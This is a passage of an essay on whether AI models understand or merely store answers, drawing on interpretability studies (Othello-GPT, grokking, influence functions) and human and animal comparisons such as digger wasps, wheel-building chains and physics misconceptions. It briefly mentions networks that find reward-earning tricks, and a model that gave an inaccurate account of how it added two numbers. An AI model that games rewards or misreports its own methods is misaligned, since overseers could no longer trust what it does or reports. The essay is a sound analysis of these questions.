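Wu could say how the map users would do on untried maps because the example specifies their search procedure, but nobody specifies the procedure a trained network uses. Keller and Eisenmann explain the problem with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers know a language model's hardware and training objective well, but not the procedure it uses to answer a particular question. Retrieving an answer and calculating it can produce the same output, so if Block is right that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, researchers have to look inside the system.

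### Reading a network and changing it

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. A probe is a separate, usually small program that researchers train to read some fact from the activations, such as whether a text mentions a politician. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the activations contain that information.

As Wu points out, finding information with a probe needn't by itself show that the network's own processing uses it. A mechanic could work out where a car has been from the mud on its wheels, but the car doesn't use the mud to steer. The probe may also be working out the information itself, with little contribution from the network. Researchers check this by training the same probe on a network with random weights.

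To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different result. They then run the rest of the network and check whether its output changes to match.

### A network that keeps track of a board

In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square now.

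Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each move only as one of 60 tokens, with nothing to indicate that E3 is next to E4 or that there was a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The researchers also trained a copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so it can't have been repeating whole games from its training data.

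A probe could read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the network couldn't have learned the right moves from examples.

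Doubt remained because the successful probe was a small neural network, while simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a sceptic's comparison with a climate model. An expert could find the jet streams in the climate model's numbers even if none of its variables stood for a jet stream, and we wouldn't say that it understands jet streams.

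*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the simple probes had failed because they were trained to classify squares as black or white. Othello-GPT instead records each square as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for these categories were up to 99.6 per cent accurate. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations could also change the recorded owner of a square, leaving only 0.10 errors per position. This makes the comparison with the climate model much less convincing, because the network represents each square and uses that representation.

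Othello-GPT uses more than its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of a game, it often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board is readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that shortcuts are enough by then, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But altering the internal board still changed the network's predictions in end games, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. According to Beckmann and Queloz, later work found many narrow rules in the same network, including one that updates certain squares only when somebody plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

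The finding doesn't depend on one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and report that all learned the layout of the board and represented it with similar features. Still, Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information, and Othello-GPT is a map user in Wu's sense. The experiments show that it uses its internal representation of the board, but they don't show that it could work out the board of another game after training.

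### From memorised sums to a method

The other well-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as the hours do on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2 with a modulus of 12. Similarly, 55 plus 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13 with a modulus of 113.

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, so a network could memorise them all and be a small version of Block's machine. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network on some of the sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training sums, getting all of them right but doing badly on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

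When the researchers examined the weights, they found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a number $a$ and a modulus $P$, it calculates the cosine and sine of $\omega a$, where $\omega=2\pi k/P$ and $k$ is how many times the full set of numbers goes round the circle. It does the same for $b$ and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$

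$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\sin\omega b.$$

Finally it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 plus 4 is 2. If the seven numbers go round the circle once, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These add up to 462.9 degrees. A full turn is 360 degrees, so this is the same direction as 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. Dropping the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 7, so the network never has to do that subtraction.

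A single circle also gives fairly high scores to the neighbouring answers 1 and 3, so the network adds the scores from several circles with different values of $k$. Two circles are enough to show the effect.

| Possible answer | Score when $k=1$ | Score when $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
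| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The correct answer's lead over the second-most-favoured answer grows from 0.38 to 1.60. The network used five circles for a modulus of 113.

To check that the network works this way, Nanda and colleagues disabled either its trigonometric parts or everything else at different stages of training, so that they could test memorisation and the trigonometric method separately. They found that the network first memorised the sums and then gradually built the method while the memorised sums were still there. Training also penalised large weights, which eventually removed the memorised material. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorised sums had been interfering with the method, so accuracy jumped only as the material was removed. For a while, then, the network failed the test despite containing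 most of a general method, a clear case of competence that performance didn't reveal.

People gave the network the sums, the training procedure and the penalty on large weights, but no trigonometry, and it learned a method that none of the examples contained. So training on answers can do more than store them. But this result is about a tiny network with one task, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

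Two papers extend the result to other networks and tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network, which received the numbers as pictures, also learned to add them with trigonometric identities. Multiplication had looked much messier, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was only because researchers had analysed it with tools suited to addition. The network had turned multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power of one fixed number. With a modulus of 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. To multiply 4 by 5, which are the fourth and fifth powers, one adds 4 and 5 to get the ninth power. This is the same as the third power, 6, which matches the usual answer of 20 after wrapping round. As with "mine" and "yours" in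 Othello, a failure to find a tidy method inside a network may only mean that nobody has looked for the right one yet.

### Which documents a model relies on

Unlike Othello-GPT and the adding network, a language model is trained on what people have written about the subjects it discusses, so we also need to know which human texts its answers depend on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents.

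The researchers used influence functions because retraining a model millions of times, leaving out a different document each time, would take far too much computation. Influence functions approximate mathematically how much a model's output would change if one document counted for slightly more or less in training. The researchers ranked the documents by their influence on answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. Then they checked whether the answer to each question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for that question.

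| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 37% | 0% |

Answers to different factual questions also depended on mostly separate sets of documents, while a document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence answers to other slope questions with different numbers. The influential documents for mathematics often gave a formula or code for finding the solution.

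Pure retrieval doesn't explain this well. If the models had retrieved their slopes, documents containing those slopes should have ranked near the top, as documents containing the facts often did. The models still relied on people having written down how to calculate a slope, but they seem to have taken that procedure from the text and applied it to new numbers. A defender of the stored-intelligence view can reply that the models may have stored procedures instead of answers. This reply makes the view much weaker, because most of what people know about arithmetic is also procedures they learned from somebody else.

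The study sampled only five million documents, a small part of the training text, so answers to the mathematical questions may have been outside the sample. The same is true of the factual answers, but well-known facts are repeated more often than the slope of a particular line, so the sample was more likely to include them. The mathematics was also very easy, and a research proof may not depend on its sources in the same way.

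### Accurate answers from unexpected methods

Other studies show that a network can be right without having learned what a person would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. The simulations followed Newton's law, according to which the force between two bodies is

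$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the forces. If it had organised what it knew about orbits around Newton's law, this should have been easy. Instead its forces were poor, and when a program searched for a formula that fitted them, it found laws that made no physical sense and that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

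Vafa and colleagues also applied this kind of test to Othello. When they trained a network further to describe the whole board, it often described a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Their test measures what a network most readily builds on when it learns something new, so the result is compatible with Othello-GPT having a readable board that it uses. It suggests that networks build most readily on whatever their training task required, and predicting legal moves doesn't require telling apart two boards that allow the same moves.

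The orbit result is strong evidence against inferring a physical theory from good predictions, but weaker evidence against understanding in general. Johannes Kepler understood a good deal about planets when he described their orbits, decades before Newton explained them.

Some of the leading models of 2026 also have trouble predicting what an action will change. *ScratchWorld* (2026) gave seven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a description of a program's current state and an action, but not the program itself. Six of the seven made mistakes only about what would change, and always gave the correct new value when they identified a change correctly. The strongest model also got some values wrong. Scores on such tasks can be misleading. In a long-horizon test, a method that just copied the old state scored 91.4 per cent on one measure, because most things stay the same, and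 zero on a measure that counted only the changes. Some of the models' failures may reflect missing information, since the program was hidden. The results also describe only the models' behaviour, so they don't show what the models were doing inside.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of pathways estimates the total, which Beckmann and Queloz give as about 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together these give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

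That is the explanation school textbooks give, and the model presumably learned it from texts like those. So the explanation looks more like stored human work than the addition does. The model's procedure is still a way of adding, though it wouldn't be strongly equivalent to a pupil's in Pylyshyn's sense, which requires the same steps. The finding is a bigger problem for anyone who treats explanations as the best evidence of understanding, because a model can calculate correctly, explain correctly how one could do the calculation, and still be wrong about the method it used.

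### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think results like these fit neither the claim that models understand as people do nor the claim that they understand nothing. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds by what the system connects.

Understanding a concept involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, mentions of it in several languages, and pictures of it. When they raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affected what the model wrote, and wasn't merely detectable inside it.

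State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and others change, such as which player holds a square in Othello. Fixed facts seem the weakest part of the scheme, because an encyclopaedia also connects Marie Curie with physics. Othello-GPT is a better example, because it has to compute the state of each new board itself.

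Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that produces them. The main example is the adding network, which replaced a large collection of memorised sums with one compact method.

They also separate crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training and then applies, from fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem. The adding network has only the first kind. When they wrote, the ARC puzzles were their main evidence that language models were poor at the second. That evidence is now out of date, because GPT-6 Astra has scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although the score doesn't show whether the model found principles in anything like the way they have in mind. Their more lasting point is that a procedure fixed during training can still be a kind of understanding. Critics who call models collections of "program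 templates" may be right about how models work, but the templates may still capture how the parts of a subject are related.

On this account, models are strange because good and bad mechanisms run side by side in them. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". They describe a model in which one circuit (a group of connected parts that performs a particular operation) could check whether a conclusion followed logically from its premises. Other parts of the model, which responded to whether the premises were plausible, sometimes overrode this circuit, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits.

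They also report an experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that comes close to separating retrieval from reasoning inside one model. The researchers removed weights that mattered only for a few particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text word for word and answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. At least in that model, recitation and reasoning depended partly on different weights. This suggests that ProofCouncil could well have transcribed one half of a proof and worked out the other.

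### Whether tracking states is enough

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) accept that networks can contain world models, but deny that having one amounts to human-level understanding. They argue against the idea, close to Craik's, that understanding consists in tracking the states of things and the rules by which they change. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

The first example comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Somebody builds a computer out of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To find out whether 641 is prime, the user puts 641 dominoes in the input row and knocks over the first. If the machine finds a divisor, the dominoes in one particular row fall, but in this case they never do. Someone who tracked every domino could explain this by saying that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell either, and could trace this back to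 the first push. A much better explanation is that 641 is prime, and no list of standing and fallen dominoes contains that fact.

Similarly, Henri Poincaré observed that most people don't think they have understood a proof when they have only checked that each step follows. They also want to know why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier proved in a single sentence that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Many mathematicians can easily verify the proof but still struggle to see why it works. A system that tracked only which step followed from which could also verify a proof without seeing why it works. The referee who found the "conceptual underpinnings" missing from ChatGPT's proof of the sixth First Proof problem made much the same complaint.

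The last example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. Bohr proposed it because heated elements give off light at distinct frequencies, which the older physics couldn't explain. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi say that a person who can picture the orbits but doesn't know about this problem hasn't understood the theory as a solution to it. This example seems less troubling for language models than for Othello-GPT. State tracking leaves out the problem Bohr was trying to solve, but a language model could easily have learned about it from textbooks, which discuss it at length.

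One could reply that a world model may include abstract states, such as one for "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi think this would make the theory impossible to refute, because its supporters could answer any objection by adding another state. They also think it would build into the states the understanding that the states were supposed to explain. This criticism is fair when someone adds states without evidence, but researchers can test whether a particular network has a state for primality. They can find a candidate, change it and see whether the network's answers about divisors change to match.

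## What the same tests show about people and animals

Psychologists mostly have to study how people and animals solve problems by changing the problem and seeing what happens. They can't work out a person's method from a table of weights, as researchers did with the network that learned modular addition. Psychologists were running these tests long before anyone trained a language model, and their results matter for the stored-intelligence view, which contrasts models with people who understand what they are doing. People often do understand, but people and animals also get a good deal right by instinct or by copying, and the tests that reveal this are much like the ones that models have failed.

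### A wasp and a moved cricket

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* feeds her young on crickets, which she paralyses with a sting. She drags the cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in for a moment, then comes out and pulls it inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside, she brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

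Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story of the wasp a standard one in cognitive science, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is really mechanical. The wasp seems to be checking that all is well in her burrow, but when something small is changed, she appears to be following a fixed routine.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) re-examined the original observations and found that they had never been so clear. Fabre found a second colony in which the wasps were no longer fooled after a few attempts, and other people's results also varied.

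| Observer | Wasp | What the wasps did |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | One made the visit 40 times; in another colony they soon dropped it |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp, on three different days, dropped it after about four to seven moves |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then a change of routine |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
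| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 made the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the routine, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 didn't finish for other reasons |

People simplified the story as they retold it. In a popular biology book of 1931, H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described the forty repeats and, in the same paragraph, the Peckhams' contrary result. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed that book among his references in 1963 but left out the contrary result. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge, and other philosophers followed them. Keijzer finds people's repetition of the story more interesting than the wasp's repetition of its behaviour.

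The visit may also have a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps go inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought the routine helped to stop prey getting stuck in the tunnel. The rest of the wasp's life is less rigid. Baerends found that one inspection of a burrow affects how much food the wasp brings to it for the rest of the day, while she also looks after other burrows. Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* reports that digger wasps can keep track of up to nine burrows, with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. Bumblebees can also learn simple tool use by watching skilled bees, according to Chittka and Rossi's *Social cognition in insects*.

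Moving the cricket is a sensible test, but one wasp's failure is weak evidence about wasps in general, and weaker still about everything else a wasp can do. Successes are also hard to interpret, because a wasp that stops making the visit after seven attempts may have noticed that it was useless or may just have lost the urge to make it.

### What fits in a genome

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour is innate, because an animal with little time to learn does better if it can function almost from birth. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a young spider can already hunt. Deer mice dig burrows in the style of their biological parents even when they grow up with foster mothers of another species.

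These abilities have to get through the genome, which is surprisingly small. The human genome has about $3\times10^9$ letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits, and the whole genome can hold at most

$$2\times 3\times10^9=6\times10^9\ \text{bits},$$

or about three quarters of a gigabyte. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^3$ connections each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. Picking out one neuron from $10^{11}$ as the target of a connection takes $\log_2 10^{11}\approx37$ bits. A complete wiring list would therefore take

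$$10^{14}\times37=3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, which Zador rounds to six orders of magnitude. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons, so specifying the target of a connection takes a little over 8 bits, and its 7,000 or so connections need fewer than 60,000 bits. Its genome has room for a full list of these connections, which Zador compares to a lookup table.

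A mammal's genes must contain rules for growing a brain, such as patterns of wiring to repeat in many places, because they can't list every connection, let alone a set of answers. These rules can produce elaborate behaviour that the animal doesn't understand, like the mouse's burrowing, but they can also produce an ability to learn. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, and its contents depend on where they are. In Wu's distinction, rats inherit the ability to make maps but have to make the maps themselves.

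Zador thinks it is misleading to compare a child's few examples with a network's millions, because the child also inherits what evolution has retained from the experience of countless earlier animals. This is a fair correction, but the small size of the genome limits how much a child can inherit this way. Its three quarters of a gigabyte has to cover the whole body as well as the brain, and natural selection is unlikely to have encoded any algebraic geometry in it. A mathematician must have learned her geometry during her own life, mostly from other people. Artificial networks have no such limit on what they inherit, since developers can copy every weight of one network into the next as a starting point.

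The limit may even be useful. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a follow-up to Zador's paper, suggests that compressing an artificial network's wiring into a small "genome" produces simple, reusable circuits. Something similar happened in the adding network, where a penalty on large weights removed the memorised sums and left the general method.

But evolution needn't have produced one general intelligence. *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) describes the human mind as a bundle of special-purpose programs, each good at one thing and bad at others. Tooby gives the example of getting stuck halfway up a cliff, where his fear of falling conflicted with his need to keep moving to reach safety. Examples like this give much less support to his further claim that no general learning algorithm can exist. Still, people do seem to have a mixture of good and bad mechanisms,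 much as Beckmann and Queloz say models do.

### A faster wheel and no better theory

People can also inherit tools and techniques without understanding them. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in Lille, in an experiment published in 2019. They rolled a wheel down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Moving the weights towards the hub makes the wheel easier to spin, while an unbalanced arrangement can give it a better start. The best wheels use both effects.

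The researchers arranged students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour on their last attempt, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible time was about 23 seconds. But on the ten questions, the first students averaged 4.6 and the fifth students 4.5.

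In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory for the next person. Their wheels didn't improve faster. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both effects, and 18 got one that covered neither. Students who received a theory about one effect understood that effect better and the other worse, probably because they stopped trying the kinds of wheel that would have shown them the other effect.

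Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the study in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster, but the researchers doubt that the ten questions measured the right thing, because people had practised building wheels and the test asked them to compare pictures of wheels. Their scores had no clear relation to the speed of the wheels they built. The theories they wrote did improve over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. An earlier version of the experiment in Lyon had also found that technical reasoning mattered.

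The Lille result shows that a group can improve a design a great deal while its members get no better at answering questions about it. It doesn't show that the students understood nothing, since they may have known things about the wheel that the questions didn't test. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* concludes that improvement needs only selective copying of whatever worked. Understanding probably helps more with simple objects. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes much of people's success in a basket-making experiment to their reasoning about causes.

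Manioc roots can be poisonous, and people have passed down ways of making them safe to eat without knowing what every step is for. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that a technique copied without this knowledge works as long as the situation stays the same. If the usual materials run out, somebody who knows why the technique works has a better chance of adapting it. Researchers used the same reasoning when they gave GPT-4 sums in base nine.

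### Children who copy what chimpanzees leave out

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary how to get food out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used it to get the food through an opening at the front. With an opaque box, the chimpanzees tended to copy both steps. With a transparent box, they could see that the stick only hit a barrier at the top, and they usually skipped that step. Children aged three and four tended to copy both steps with either box.

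By this test, the chimpanzees seem to understand the box better than the children do, but the children may have other reasons for copying useless steps. Derek Lyons and colleagues praised children for pointing out "silly" unnecessary steps, yet the children went on copying such steps. Lyons thought that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be necessary. Ben Kenward found that preschool children protested when a puppet left out a useless step, which suggests that they thought the step was part of doing the task properly. A child who copies a useless step may therefore misunderstand the box, or may understand that adults often have rules about how to do things, and the original experiment can't show which. Copying every step is also sensible in tasks like preparing manioc, where a learner may not know which steps remove the poison.

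ProofCouncil did something similar when it kept Schwartz's labels, which didn't affect whether the proof worked. Such a detail is excellent evidence of copying, but much weaker evidence that the copier doesn't understand the rest.

Results with young children can also disappear in later tests. Mitchell's lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes trying to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up, and a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful characters. Critics noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom, the infants preferred the square. The original researchers objected to details of that experiment, but in 2024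 a much larger replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks claims about AI rarely get such persistent scrutiny.

### Zips, toilets and helicopters

Adults often don't understand the devices they use every day, and they tend not to realise it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood things like zips, flush toilets, locks and helicopters. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of these worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after questions such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards. The first participants were 16 graduate students at Yale, but later experiments found the same effect in other groups.

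Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People's ratings fell much less when the questions were about geographical facts, and hardly at all for procedures such as baking or for the plots of films, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence. One likely reason for it is that people can see many of a device's parts while using it, and mistake what they can see for what they know.

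The study measured people's opinions of their own understanding, so it doesn't show how much they could have worked out with the device in front of them. But it shows that a person's fluent confidence is a poor sign of understanding. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a wrong explanation of how it had added 36 and 59, so there is no special reason to trust a model's fluent explanation either.

### Solving the problem and missing the physics

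University physics students provide the best human parallel to a model that gives correct definitions and then misapplies them. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics that requires almost no calculation. In one question, a large lorry hits a small car, and students have to compare the forces the two exert on each other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but many students who can recite the law say the lorry exerts more. When Eric Mazur gave the test at Harvard, a student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or the way they thought about these things.

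Richard Hake collected results from 62 courses with more than 6,500 students in 1998. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class made:

$$g=\frac{\text{final score}-\text{initial score}}{100-\text{initial score}}.$$

The average was 0.23 for the 14 courses that used traditional teaching and 0.48 for the 48 courses where students regularly discussed problems and got immediate feedback. A class that started at 40 per cent would therefore finish at about 54 per cent in a typical traditional course and 69 per cent in a typical course with discussion and feedback.

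Practice with ordinary problems doesn't seem to fix this. Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak studied 27 Korean students who had solved an estimated average of 1,500 textbook problems each. The students had little trouble with the formulas but still had many of the usual misconceptions. Those who had solved more problems didn't understand the concepts noticeably better.

Hake's teachers weren't assigned their methods at random, so better teachers may have chosen the interactive ones. Kim and Pak's sample was small. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller questioned whether the inventory measures one coherent concept of force, because students' answers to related questions weren't very consistent. But someone who only partly understood force would probably also answer inconsistently.

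Nobody credits Newton with the intelligence in these students' homework. It is more natural to say that the students have learned some procedures and can use them on new numbers, but haven't grasped what a force is. We can describe a model that does well on standard problems and badly on conceptual ones in the same way. This is more informative than saying that the model either understands physics or merely stores it.

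### Why an exam pass is better evidence about a person

People trust physics exams, even though someone can pass them without understanding physics, mainly because a person can't store very much. Someone who read for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about 110 million words in ten years. Developers train even a small language model such as SmolLM3 on tens of thousands of times as much text.

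People also forget most of the wording of what they read. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs played people recorded passages and then tested them on one of the sentences. After less than half a minute of further speech, they could barely tell whether its wording had changed, but they usually noticed if its meaning had. A student preparing for an exam on a whole subject will normally find it easier to learn how the subject works than to memorise answers to every possible question.

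A model's training text may include many versions of the same question, with answers. Its weights can't hold all that text word for word, but a model is most likely to memorise what recurs, and popular exam questions appear in many places. This is why a storing system had such a good chance of passing a published exam in the earlier Bayesian example. A test has "construct validity" if it measures the general ability it is supposed to measure, and Mitchell makes the related point that an exam may have this validity for people but not for a model.

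The difference is one of degree. A student who has practised on ten years of past papers may also pass an exam by recognising the questions, which is why teachers change the questions.

### Giving both sides the same test

Comparisons can also be unfair to machines. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. For instance, critics say that neural networks need far too many examples, work in ways nobody can inspect, and find tricks that earn rewards without solving the problem. Buckner replies that human learning uses more examples than common sense supposes, that human decisions are also hard to inspect, and that people are notorious for chasing rewards in unintended ways. He doesn't claim that these similarities prove the networks are intelligent.

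Chaz Firestone applies the distinction between performance and competence to both people and machines. Some image-recognition programs confidently label patterns that look like television static as "armadillo" or some other object. This seems absurd partly because a person could call the pattern static, while the program has to choose from a fixed list of objects. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people the pattern with the program's label and some alternatives, people picked the program's label more often than chance would predict. Part of the apparent difference between people and programs therefore came from the answers available to them. The program still makes a mistake that a person normally wouldn't, but the mistake is less mysterious.

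Practice also affects test results. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested language models on nested sentences such as "The key that the men near the door hold is rusty", which require a reader to match "is" with "key" and "hold" with "men". The models did worse than chance on the hardest kind, and people did better than the models. But Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and training beforehand, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, which was still much less preparation than the people had, large models did better than the people. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people might have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

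Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two mistakes this kind of comparison can lead to. One is to blame a failure on a lack of competence when something incidental caused it, such as a confusing request or a limit on how much the model could write. The other is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. The adding network's use of angles, for example, works well even though people don't add that way.

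Allowances like these can go too far. A tester who keeps rewriting the prompt until the model succeeds may be supplying the missing step. Worked examples may also teach the model an ability instead of revealing one it already had. Lampinen's comparison is convincing because he gave the models less help than the people got.

### How to judge a person or a machine

Suppose someone wants to know whether a student, or a language model, understands that two colliding objects push on each other equally hard.

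A tester can start by varying the problem, asking about a skater pushing off from a wall, a magnet pulling a nail, or a car hitting a stationary lorry. Someone who has only learned that the answer to the lorry question is "equal" may not recognise the other cases. As the wasps showed, it is best to try several changes, and to test more than one individual before drawing conclusions about the whole kind.

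A test of understanding should ask people both to explain an idea and to use it. A student may recite Newton's third law and still think that a lorry pushes harder on a car than the car pushes back when they collide. A mechanic may predict collisions well but explain them badly. Doing well at only one of these tasks is evidence of partial understanding, and it helps to say which part the person has.

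Another check is whether the answer was available to copy. The Force Concept Inventory has been in circulation since 1992, so a model's correct answer to one of its questions is weak evidence of understanding. The tester may also give away the answer during the test. A German horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums, and in 1904 an official inquiry decided that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that the horse failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the questioner's expression change, and questioners couldn't suppress these changes even when they tried. A tester might similarly give a model hints by rephrasing a question whenever its answer is wrong.

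Another useful test would be to teach something new. The tester could invent a world in which the heavier object always pushes twice as hard, and ask what would happen to two skaters there. In a harder version, the student or model would have to work out the rule from the results of some collisions, or from collisions they chose to observe. As with Wu's map users, failing this test wouldn't rule out whatever understanding of ordinary collisions the other tests had found.

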